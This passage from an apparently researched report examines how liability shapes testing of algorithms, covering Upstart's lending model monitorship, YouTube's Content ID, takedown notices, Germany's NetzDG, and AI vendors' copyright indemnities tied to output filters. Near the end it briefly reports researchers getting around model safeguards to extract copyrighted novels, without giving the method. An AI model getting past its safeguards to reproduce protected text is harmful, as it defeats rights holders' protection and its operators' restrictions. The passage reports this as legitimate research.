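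Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either alternative would have increased its revenue. Its banks and investors would have borne the expected loss, and Upstart said they were highly sensitive to accuracy. If so, the obstacle was what buyers wanted from the model as a financial product. Some of those buyers were banks with their own fair-lending duties, but Upstart evidently didn't expect them to accept even a small loss of accuracy for a smaller gap.

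### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended that Upstart use its method on future models rather than adopt Model 2. According to Relman Colfax's final report (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations. It agreed to search for alternatives whenever a group's ratio fell significantly below 0.90, and to reject alternatives that created large new gaps for other groups. It would not agree to treat a fairer model as accurate enough just because its error was within one standard error of the existing model's.

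Upstart instead tests both models on the same loans and measures the difference in accuracy, as in the last column of the example. A fairer model fails this test if it is consistently less accurate, even if only slightly. The monitor replied that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. It noted that some lenders accept the same loss of accuracy for a smaller disparity as they tolerate in a model before rebuilding it.

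Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the test was whether less discriminatory means could "reasonably" achieve the lender's purpose "as well", and that wording is vague enough to support either position.

Both tests have problems. Upstart's test becomes stricter with more data, until even a trivial loss of accuracy would reject a fairer model. The monitor's test allows a larger loss when measurements are noisier, which seems arbitrary. If the monitor had used 15 batches of loans instead of five, its limit would have been about 5 points instead of 10, and Model 2 would have barely passed.

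Upstart usually doesn't update its model for a gain of less than 1 point, because the update wouldn't be worth the cost. This suggests that the company could ignore a loss of half a point, but that 4.8 points matter to it, since it would normally replace a model to gain that much. A limit on lost profit would be more meaningful than either statistical test, but someone would have to decide how much profit a smaller gap is worth.

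The choice of test can make the rest of the process ineffective. Engineers have usually tuned the existing model to minimize its error, so a fairer one will often do slightly worse by the same measure. A lender that accepts no loss in accuracy will rarely switch. In that case, Relman Colfax warned, "even an elaborate model testing protocol risks simply becoming window-dressing." The lender would have extensive records of its search, but borrowers would get much the same decisions as before. Upstart says that its approach can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor didn't verify this.

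Upstart also said it had developed a better search method, adversarial debiasing, which uses a second model to find disparities in the first and help correct them. It planned to use this method when a group's ratio was below 0.80, or when the model both had a large disparity and overestimated a group's risk of default. In other cases between 0.80 and 0.90, it would use an older method, citing operating cost. The monitor recommended using adversarial debiasing whenever the ratio was below 0.90, if it really worked.

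Stopping at 0.80 looks like designing for the four-fifths rule, but a vendor that cared only about the rule would hardly have agreed to search at 0.90. The monitorship also went further than the pymetrics audit, because Upstart's critics helped arrange it and the monitor could question the company's choice of threshold in public.

### Other evidence that fairer models cost little

Model 2 is some of the best public evidence that a search can narrow an approval gap with little loss in performance. Upstart paid for the work, but the result was inconvenient for the company. Most other published results come from organizations that benefit from showing that such searches work.

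The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group that also advises lenders, applied a fairness technique to mortgage models. Samad and colleagues, most of whom work there, report that it reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, with no loss of accuracy. The alliance also runs a platform where lenders can try such techniques.

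Upstart's chief executive testified to Congress that a more accurate credit model leads to significantly higher approval rates, especially for groups such as Black and Hispanic applicants (Girouard, 2021). He was comparing Upstart's model with a traditional one. His testimony doesn't conflict with the monitor's findings, because he could be right about that comparison even if a fairer model was available to Upstart.

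These results are plausible, and some lenders told Black and colleagues about similar searches. But a vendor has little reason to publish a search that found nothing. The published successes therefore show that a model can be made less discriminatory with little loss of accuracy, but not how often a lender could expect that result.

### Washington abandons disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allowed. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B that November to carry out the order. In spring 2026, the CFPB told Congress that it had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. It was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

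The bureau issued the final rule in April 2026. It states that ECOA does not provide for the "effects test", another term for disparate impact (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The rule also restricts special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed such a program during the monitorship as another way to help underserved borrowers.

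Four organizations sued in May to overturn the rule (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). Two of them, SolasAI and BLDS, sell fair-lending analysis. SolasAI makes software to find and reduce bias in credit models, and a BLDS statistician had worked on the Upstart monitorship. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on July 21. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that briefing will continue into January 2027.

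Lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest, a student lender, for $2.5 million. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. It also alleged that one model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. Earnest agreed to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models.

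Courts may also reject the bureau's reading of ECOA, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes. But ECOA protects a lender that relies in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later overturns the rule. A lender that stopped testing its personal loans could try to use this safe harbor, which doesn't depend on how its model treats applicants.

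### Did lenders stop testing?

The change should help show why lenders buy tests, because it affected some lenders more than others. If they mainly want legal cover, testing should fall most for credit cards and personal loans, and less for mortgages or in states that enforce their own laws. Demand for explanation tools should stay steady, since the rule didn't remove the duty to explain denials. If lenders want fairer models regardless of the law, testing should continue for all loan types and in every state.

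There is little public evidence so far. The plaintiffs allege that BLDS and SolasAI have already lost work because lenders are reducing or eliminating demand for such services. If so, some lenders reacted within weeks of the final rule, before it took effect. The National Fair Housing Alliance adds that the rule removes the "primary incentive" for lenders to hire it. To sue, these plaintiffs must show that the rule harmed them, so they have reason to emphasize lost business. Still, it is significant that organizations that provide fairness testing believe liability creates most of the demand for it.

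Other evidence suggests that lenders will keep at least some of their tests. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises them not to abandon disparate impact analysis, since other laws still apply. When the bureau asked for comments on its proposal, a trade group whose members include Upstart defended disparate impact liability as a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination". Its members may believe this, but a company that has already invested in testing might also want its competitors to face the same requirement.

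Lenders or vendors could also continue the work under another name, for instance by describing a search for fairer models as a way to approve more creditworthy customers. There is little public evidence of whether they do this, but they have a motive. The plaintiffs cite comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce as signs that lenders fear the bureau will treat efforts to reduce disparities as intentional discrimination. If lenders do fear this, those that bought these searches for legal cover could now cancel them for the same reason.

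This fear makes any decline in testing harder to interpret. A lender that wanted a fairer model for its own sake might also stop testing, because it had become legally risky as well as less useful in court.

Outsiders would also struggle to see the effect on borrowers. Mortgage lenders have to report applicants' race and the outcome of each application, and much of this data is public. No similar system covers credit cards or personal loans, where federal liability has fallen most. Upstart, its critics and the monitor jointly recommended creating one in 2024. Without it, researchers may learn that the testing firms lost customers but not whether approval gaps grew.

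## Content ID and other filters built around platform liability

Rejected loan applicants can, in principle, sue a lender whose model treats their group unfairly. People whose posts a platform wrongly removes can rarely sue the platform, although a copyright owner can sue it for leaving an infringing post up. Platforms therefore have a strong legal reason to avoid leaving infringing posts up, but only a weak one to avoid removing lawful posts. A copyright filter can perform well at catching infringement and still hurt many people who have infringed nothing.

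### The safe harbor in section 512

Section 512 of US copyright law, created by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, protects online companies from damages when their users infringe copyright. To keep this protection, a company that hosts uploads, such as YouTube, must register an agent to receive complaints. It must remove material quickly when a rights holder sends a proper notice or when it learns of an infringement in some other way. It can't profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also have, and reasonably apply, a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. It doesn't have to search uploads for infringement.

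An uploader who thinks a removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. The company then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the rights holder sues. If the company follows this procedure, the uploader can't win damages from it for a good-faith removal, even if the material was lawful. Someone who knowingly sends a false notice can be liable, but courts have mostly asked whether the sender honestly believed the claim, so a careless sender faces little risk.

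Suppose a platform receives a notice about a video and thinks there is only a 10% chance that the notice is right. If the video does infringe and the platform leaves it up, there is a 2% chance that the owner sues, which would cost $100,000 in damages and legal fees. The expected cost of leaving it up is

0.10 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $200

Removing the video costs the platform perhaps $5 in lost advertising, so the platform removes it even though it is probably lawful. With these numbers, the platform would leave a video up only if the chance of infringement were below 0.25%. Checking the video first would also cost more than it saved. A reviewer who was always right would save the platform $5 nine times out of ten, or $4.50 on average, which buys a few minutes of a reviewer's time. The uploader may lose much more than $5, but the platform doesn't bear that loss.

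These numbers are invented, though US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes. Removing lawful videos can also hurt a real platform, since popular creators can complain loudly or leave, but most uploaders are not popular creators.

### Why YouTube does more than the law requires

YouTube introduced its filter, Content ID, in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over users' uploads. Rights holders give YouTube copies of their songs, films or programs. Software reduces each copy to a fingerprint, a compact description of its sound or images, and compares new uploads with a database of these fingerprints.

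When the software finds a match, it places a claim on the video and applies a policy that the rights holder chose in advance. The rights holder can block the video, collect its advertising revenue, or just track how many people watch it, and can choose different policies for different countries. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, collecting the revenue is the most common policy for music, and a claim usually doesn't affect the uploader's account. A formal removal request, however, can lead to a copyright strike, and YouTube closes accounts that get several.

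The safe harbor doesn't require this matching, but YouTube had legal reasons to do it. In 2007 it was unclear how courts would decide what a platform "knew" about its users' uploads, and the Viacom case wasn't settled until 2014. A studio that earns money from Content ID also has less reason to sue. In Europe, filtering has since become closer to a legal duty. Homar (2023), in *Algorithmic Enforcement of Copyright*, describes Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive, which requires platforms to filter infringing content.

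The commercial reasons may matter more by now. Rights holders chose to collect revenue on over 90% of claims in 2025, and had received more than $12 billion through the system by the end of 2024. YouTube normally keeps a share of a video's advertising revenue, so it earns more when a claimed video stays up with ads than when it is removed. *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) notes that automated enforcement may let platforms be more open to some kinds of user content, but may also burden fair use, the lawful use of other people's work for purposes such as criticism or parody.

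Content ID may also protect YouTube from competitors. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* puts the cost of the company's copyright tools at hundreds of millions of dollars. The digital rights group EFF argues that if lawmakers required such filters, no competitor could afford to match them, which would guarantee YouTube's dominance.

The history of Content ID supports the view that the desire for legal cover can lead companies to fund better performance. A threat of liability helped create a filter that now finds more than two billion matches a year, and the revenue from it gives YouTube a reason to keep it even if the threat fades. But the rights holders who benefit want the filter to find their own work. They gain little when it correctly leaves someone else's video alone, and they can even earn money from a mistaken claim.

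### What a low dispute rate shows

The latest figures are for 2025, from YouTube's transparency report as summarized in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

| Content ID in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51% of claims) |
| Disputes that uploaders won | about 8.7 million (67.4% of disputes) |
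| Claims that reached the point where the rights holder had to sue or give up | 10,698 |

The number of claims rose 14% from 2024. Only 4,454 rights holders used Content ID, but they accounted for more than 99% of all copyright actions on YouTube. Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the 10,698 claims that reached the last stage led to a lawsuit.

If every uploader who received a mistaken claim disputed it, and disputes succeeded only against mistaken claims, the error rate would be about 0.35%. If only one in 20 of those uploaders filed a dispute, the rate would be about 7%, or more than 170 million mistaken claims a year. The report doesn't count uploaders who had a good case but didn't dispute the claim, so we can't tell from it which rate is closer to the truth.

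Uploaders have plenty of reasons not to dispute a Content ID claim. Many earn no advertising revenue, so they lose little when a claim diverts it. Others don't know that a song is in the public domain or that fair use might protect them. An uploader who keeps disputing a claim also risks a formal removal request and a strike.

The 8.7 million successful disputes are also hard to interpret. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the rights holder doesn't answer a dispute within 30 days, so some of these disputes probably involved valid claims that nobody defended.

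Uploaders object much more often when they lose the whole video. In 2025, they challenged 9.9% of removals that rights holders had requested through YouTube's public webform, about 19 times the dispute rate for Content ID. This is partly because anyone can use the form, so it attracts more abuse. YouTube judged more than 6% of webform requests to be likely false claims of ownership. In November 2026, for instance, IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026) reported that Media Nov Records had forced a musician's recording of a Bulgarian folk song off YouTube. The song is in the public domain, and the company later withdrew its claim.

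Restricting access seems to reduce mistakes. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, uploaders challenged over 7% of webform removals in the second half of 2023, but fewer than 2% of removals through two tools with more limited access. All three methods take the video down, so the gap can't come only from differences in the uploader's stakes. But uploaders might be more willing to challenge an unknown individual than a large company.

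A better way to measure accuracy is to upload material whose copyright status is known. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand private videos for *Out of Tune?* and recorded which ones Content ID claimed. It claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. Enforcement was also more effective for major labels than for independent ones. *Out of Tune?* calls the technology advanced and blames the rules around it. The paper attributes the wrongful claims to copyright trolls, who claim rights they don't have, and the uneven enforcement mainly to YouTube's rules about who can use the system.

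The share of real claims that are wrong also depends on what people upload, so it can differ from the 45% figure. If 900 of every 1,000 uploads used music that someone could rightly claim, Content ID would make 495 correct claims and 45 wrong ones at the rates in the study, so about 8% of claims would be wrong. If only 500 of the 1,000 used such music, it would make 275 correct claims and 225 wrong ones, so 45% would be wrong. Ordinary uploads may also be easier or harder to classify than the test videos. But even if only 8% of claims were wrong, that would be many times the dispute rate.

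A small label whose songs aren't in the database gets little from the filter, while the major labels that could afford a billion-dollar lawsuit seem well served. We would expect roughly this result if YouTube had built the system to satisfy the companies most likely to sue.

### Errors in takedown notices

Most platforms have no Content ID and rely on notices. The best-known study of the quality of these notices is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield. They reviewed a random sample of 1,826 removal requests by hand. The sample came from more than 108 million requests that a public archive had collected over six months in 2013, nearly all of them for Google's web search.

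In 4.2% of the requests, the targeted page clearly didn't match the work that the sender wanted to protect. If that rate held for the whole set, about 4.5 million requests were aimed at the wrong material. Some 28.4% of the requests raised clear questions about their validity, such as a possible fair use or a failure to identify the work properly. Many of these might still have been valid, so the 28.4% isn't an error rate. In a separate sample from Google's image search, about 70% were questionable, but one person had sent more than half of them.

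These errors are in the senders' requests, some of which Google refused. The interviews in the same study are better evidence of over-removal. Some smaller hosts said they removed material even when they doubted the notice, because they feared losing the safe harbor. A small Dutch experiment from 2004 also found over-removal. The group Bits of Freedom placed a text long out of copyright with ten hosting companies and sent them bogus complaints, and seven took it down.

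Newer figures cover the volume of removal requests more than their accuracy. Google Search received over five billion requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, compared with 250,000 a year fifteen years earlier. Many concerned pages that weren't in Google's index. Van der Sar, in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, found that most pages reported by the largest sender in November 2026 weren't in the index either. Such requests silence nobody, but they suggest that the sender's software hardly checks what it reports. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2016 study's manual review on this scale, so we don't know whether the share of mistaken requests has risen or fallen.

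### Germany's fines and the EU's appeals

Germany applied a similar incentive to illegal speech. Its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018 and covered social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, a network had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours and most other illegal posts within a week. Companies that systematically failed faced fines of up to €50 million. There was no fine for removing lawful posts, so critics predicted that platforms would delete anything doubtful.

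From January to June 2018, the period covered by the platforms' first reports, YouTube removed or blocked 27% of the items that people reported under the law, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%. If fear of fines had dominated, these shares should have been much higher. One explanation is that the fines were for systematic failures, so a single wrong decision to leave a post up cost very little.

But the reports leave out a lot. Platforms typically checked posts against their own worldwide rules first, and a company that wanted to avoid German fines could remove more under those rules. Facebook reported only 1,704 challenged posts, compared with more than 200,000 each at YouTube and Twitter, partly because its complaint form was hard to find. In 2019, German authorities fined the company €2 million for reporting complaints incompletely.

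*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, looked at comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of them were legal, depending on the country and platform. These figures are weaker evidence of over-removal than they appear, because people who run pages can delete comments too, and platforms may legitimately ban spam or insults that the law allows. The study has no estimate of how many of the comments would have stayed up without NetzDG.

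There is also evidence that NetzDG reduced the harm it targeted. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that posts about refugees became less hateful, and that anti-refugee crimes fell more in places where more people used far-right social media. So a one-sided penalty can bring benefits. Whether it is good policy depends partly on how much lawful speech it also removes, which nobody has measured well.

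The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most platforms since February 2024 and largely replaced NetzDG, also tries to discourage wrongful removals. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why and offer a free appeal that software alone can't decide. The user can also go to an independent dispute body, and the platform pays that body's fees if the user wins. Platforms must suspend people who frequently send clearly unfounded complaints.

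We can add this to the earlier example. Suppose appeals, fees and the risk of fines raise the cost of a wrongful removal from $5 to $50, while a correct one still costs $5. Removing the video without checking now has an expected cost of

0.90 × $50 + 0.10 × $5 = $45.50

A perfectly accurate review that costs $20 would bring this down to $20.50, because the platform would then remove the video only if it infringed. The platform would pay for the review, even though its liability for infringing videos hasn't changed. The effect depends on users appealing. If only one wronged user in 20 appealed, the average cost of a wrongful removal would be much closer to $5 than $50, and the platform would go back to removing videos without reviewing them.

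For this reason, the act's other checks may matter more. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their systems create, including risks to free expression. They must also pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. Researchers can use this access to examine removals that nobody appealed, as the Content ID experiment did from outside the platform. The European Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

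But the dispute bodies' decisions aren't binding, and platforms choose their own auditors. An auditor can confirm that a platform has an appeals process without testing how often it removes content wrongly. The act also keeps a version of the old asymmetry, because a host can still lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly.

### What changed after Cox v. Sony

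In March 2026, the US Supreme Court removed much of the liability that had made the section 512 safe harbor valuable to internet providers. Sony and other record labels had sued the internet provider Cox Communications in 2018 because it kept serving subscribers after learning that rights holders had accused them of piracy. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

Cox had a policy for repeat infringers, with a long series of warnings and suspensions. In an earlier case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the policy didn't qualify Cox for the safe harbor, because its staff had routinely reconnected customers soon after cutting them off. The court looked at how Cox applied its policy, whereas employment judges often accepted a grievance procedure without asking whether it worked.

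The Supreme Court made that question much less important. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that a provider is contributorily liable for users' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve known pirates isn't enough. In *U.S. Supreme Court Sides with Cox in Landmark Internet Copyright Case* (2026), Cox Communications celebrated the ruling as confirming that internet providers "are not copyright police".

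All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reports that Justices Sotomayor and Jackson objected to the majority's reasoning. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) summarizes Sotomayor's opinion as saying that the ruling leaves providers no meaningful incentive to adopt strong policies against infringement to qualify for the safe harbor. Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin* reports that Cox's lawyer agreed at oral argument that the safe harbor would no longer "do anything at all".

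Cotropia and Gibson (2026) defend the ruling in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, arguing that Congress meant the safe harbor to guarantee protection to companies that met its conditions, not to define who is liable, and left the rest to the courts. They may be right about the law, but this doesn't answer Sotomayor's point about incentives, because a provider that faces no liability gains nothing from a guarantee against it. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, replies that the decision "did not tell ISPs to ignore infringement". That is true, but the decision did remove most of the legal risk of ignoring it.

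By late April, soon after the Cox ruling, record labels had dropped lawsuits seeking $2.6 billion from Verizon and $1.6 billion from Optimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026). RCN has since told a court that it is the only US internet provider still facing such a case, Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit*.

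There is no good public evidence yet on whether providers disconnect fewer subscribers. They don't routinely publish how many accounts they close for piracy, so a provider could stop closing them without the public knowing. If terminations fall, rights holders will lose a deterrent, but some households will keep their internet access after a guest or child pirates something.

The ruling's effect on hosts such as YouTube is less clear. Cotropia and Gibson point out that a host could previously be liable if it ignored a notice about a specific video. It might now argue that ignoring the notice doesn't prove it intended the infringement. In *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*, Van der Sar reports that a federal judge in Seattle refused, despite the ruling, to throw out the judgment against a Ukrainian host that had advertised its indifference to takedown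 notices.

YouTube's figures for 2025 predate the decision, so they can't show whether filtering has changed. Content ID brings in revenue and European law still requires filtering, so YouTube has reasons to keep it whatever US courts decide. But internet providers lose a paying customer every time they disconnect someone. If they did this mainly for legal cover, terminations should fall sharply while Content ID claims continue to grow.

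## Copyright indemnities that require customers to keep filters on

YouTube runs Content ID itself, and people who upload videos can't turn it off. Companies that sell generative AI often let the customer control the filter, and several promise to pay if the customer keeps it on and is still sued over what the model produced.

Generative models learn from other people's writing, code and pictures, and sometimes reproduce parts of it. A company that publishes the output can therefore infringe copyright without knowing it. Not knowing is no defense under US law, because direct infringement carries strict liability. A record of careful testing helps much less than it would in a negligence case, and someone else's promise to pay is more useful.

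### Microsoft's promise and its conditions

Microsoft first made such a promise in September 2023 for its Copilot assistants, excluding free and consumer products. It soon added Azure OpenAI Service, which businesses use to build their own products on OpenAI's models. In its announcement, Microsoft promised to defend these customers and pay any judgments against them, and presented this as a response to their concerns about liability.

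The promise, now called the Customer Copyright Commitment, extends a duty Microsoft already had to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims. Under Microsoft's product terms, this duty covers a model's output if the customer meets five conditions:

1. It hasn't disabled or evaded the content filters or other safety systems.
2. It doesn't use the output in a way that it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe.
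3. It has sufficient rights to the material it gave the model, including any data it used to customize the model.
4. The claim isn't about trademarks. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of an AI-made logo that happens to resemble an existing one.
5. If the customer can configure the product's safety systems, it has adopted every measure on a separate list.

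Meeting the conditions also frees the customer from its own contractual duty to defend Microsoft against such claims. A customer that doesn't meet one of them could therefore lose Microsoft's help and have to defend Microsoft as well.

The main requirements in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* date from December 2023. The customer must give the model a standing instruction to avoid copyright infringement. It must also test whether its product reproduces other people's content, fix any significant problem that persists, and keep a report of the results.

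If the product writes text, the customer must set the filter for protected text to block matches and must also block jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. If the product writes code, the customer can have the filter label matches instead of blocking them, but must then follow the license of any code it labels. Microsoft added no filter requirement for generating images.

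When someone sues, the customer has to prove that it met Microsoft's conditions for coverage. Some customers show users text while the filter is still checking it, so that the product feels faster. If the filter then flags that text, Microsoft won't cover it, although it does cover copying that the filter misses.

Customers also must track changes. Microsoft generally gives them six months to adopt a new measure for an existing product. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) reports that Microsoft deleted the paragraph listing Copilot Studio, a tool for building custom assistants, as a covered product in June without announcing it. Copilot Studio was still covered under the list of required measures, which Microsoft had updated in March. But if customers connected an outside model to Copilot Studio, the model's output was covered only if the model ran in Azure OpenAI with the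 required measures.

### What other vendors promise

The table compares OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Google Cloud's service terms, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Adobe appears twice because its terms for marketing software (Adobe, 2025) differ from those for its Firefly image generator (Adobe's *PSLT*, 2025). The source for OpenAI's cap is ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms.

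| Vendor | Claims covered | Filter condition | Cap on the indemnity | Other exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Infringing output | No cover if the customer or its users disabled, ignored or didn't use a relevant filter | None | Modified output, output combined with others' products, trademark use, beta services |
| Google Cloud | Infringing output; Google's use of training data | No cover for output if the customer disregarded, disabled, modified or circumvented filters | Depends on the main agreement | Modified output, trademark use, use after a rights holder's notice |
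| Anthropic | Infringing output and training data, for paid use | None named | None | Modified or combined output, patented inventions in output, trademark use |
| Adobe, Experience Cloud | Infringing output | No cover for claims that arise from disabling, modifying or circumventing filters | Depends on the main agreement | Modified or combined output, trademark use |
| Adobe, Express with Firefly | Output that infringes copyright, patent, trademark, publicity or privacy rights | None named | Depends on the main agreement | Modified or combined output, the context of use |

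The exclusions for modified and combined output, if read literally, could remove much of the protection for ordinary commercial use, though a court might read them more narrowly. A designer who makes a picture with Firefly will usually crop it or put words on it, and a developer who uses OpenAI's model almost always combines its output with other software. Microsoft's terms are more generous, excluding modified output only if the customer knew or should have known that it was likely to infringe.

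Under OpenAI's terms, a business can also lose its indemnity because of what its users did. Google's indemnity excludes use after a notice, which creates an incentive much like the one in the copyright safe harbor. Even when a complaint is weak, the customer has reason to withdraw lawful material, because continuing to use it would end the indemnity.

Smaller vendors often promise less. Only 33% of AI vendors indemnified customers against intellectual property claims, according to figures from the contract-rating company TermScout that Stanford's CodeX center published in March 2025. Many deployers buy from a company that has built its product on someone else's model. The model's developer may indemnify that company, but the company's customers get only the protection it chooses to pass on.

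### What a filter can and can't catch

Microsoft's text filter compares what a model writes with an index of song lyrics, news articles, recipes and selected web pages. Microsoft built it because many customers feared infringement claims, according to the announcement of the filter's general release (Shao, 2024). A separate filter compares generated code with public code on GitHub.

Microsoft doesn't explain its matching method in detail, but a simple version shows the difficulty. Suppose a filter looks for any five consecutive words that also appear in an indexed work, and the index contains this sentence:

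The old lamp went out just before the storm reached the town.

A model that wrote "The old lamp went dark just before the storm hit the town" would have changed only two of the 12 words, but no run of five words would match. A filter that looked for shorter runs or approximate matches would catch more copying but also block more ordinary phrases.

Copyright can also protect things that text matching would miss, such as a distinctive character or a detailed plot. The law generally doesn't protect style, so a filter that lets through a convincing imitation of an author's style hasn't missed an infringement, though the author may resent it. The filter can also block lawful text, such as a short quotation in a review.

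Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact copy of the training data and found that models still produced close variants of what they had memorized (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022).

Like Content ID, the filter can't match a work that isn't in its index. Microsoft says the code index in its Content Safety service is current only through April 6, 2023, so it lacks code published on GitHub since then.

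### How much models still reproduce

Models vary widely in how much copyrighted text they reproduce. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover books from four commercial models released in 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1.

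These companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The result is also weak evidence of what a typical customer would encounter. Anyone who deliberately extracts a famous novel should know that the output is likely to infringe, so the indemnities wouldn't cover it. Customers who copy something by accident need cover most.

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of copying by giving popular chatbots ordinary tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial. Up to 15% of the chatbots' text overlapped with passages on the internet. Much of the overlap was probably stock phrasing that nobody owns, but text people wrote for the same tasks overlapped far less.

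In tests, instructing the models not to copy reduced copying on average but didn't reliably prevent the worst cases, in which nearly everything the model wrote was already online. The instruction Microsoft requires is therefore probably worth having, but it is weakest against the long copies most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

### Where the large claims come from

The largest known payment concerned how a vendor obtained its training data. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a class action by authors. In June, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on the books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

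US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when the infringement is willful. For 500,000 books, that comes to between $375 million and $75 billion. Anthropic paid four times the minimum and could have owed far more at trial.

The plaintiffs didn't allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. Alsup noted that Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and its users, and wrote that infringing output would have made it a different case. The filter therefore seems to have helped Anthropic legally, though it couldn't excuse the piracy.

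In the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in another case about training on books, mainly because the plaintiffs had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Experts in that case could get no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book from Meta's Llama models. Yet researchers reported in 2025 that one Llama model had memorized almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. A customer who tests a model on one set of works may therefore learn little about others.

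Courts and plaintiffs have also started to focus on output. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in German song lyrics by memorizing them in its models and by reproducing them in answers. It held OpenAI, not the users who asked for them, responsible for the answers. In the US, Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters.

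In all these cases, the rights holders sued the vendor. One suit against a vendor can cover millions of uses, and the vendor usually has more money than its customers. A rights holder would also struggle to find a copied paragraph in a customer's internal report. Because most of the risk fell on the vendor, the billion-dollar settlement is a poor measure of what an indemnity is worth to a customer.

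The Supreme Court's Cox ruling could change this in the US. If courts decide that the customer makes the infringing copy, the ruling may protect the vendor from most such claims. Copyright owners would then have more reason to sue customers, and vendors might have to pay for infringing output mainly because of their indemnities.

### Does the condition make filters better?

Making indemnity conditional on the filter gives customers a stronger reason to use it. A hypothetical customer has a 0.3% chance each year of facing a copyright claim that costs $2 million, and the filter cuts that chance to 0.1%.

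| Customer's choice | Expected cost of claims |
|---|---|
| Filter off | $6,000 |
| Filter on, no indemnity | $2,000 |
| Filter on, with indemnity | $0 |

The filter is worth $4,000 to the customer without the indemnity and $6,000 with it. If slower responses and wrongly blocked text cost the customer $5,000, the customer will turn the filter on only if the indemnity comes with it. Legal cover improves performance when the buyer has to do something useful to get it, as in the earlier arithmetic about audit files.

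The vendor has a reason to improve the filter too. If it has 10,000 such customers and all of them meet the conditions, it can expect to pay $20 million a year for copying that the filter misses. Halving the misses would save it $10 million a year. The vendor is also better placed than its customers to improve the filter, since it controls the index and the model.

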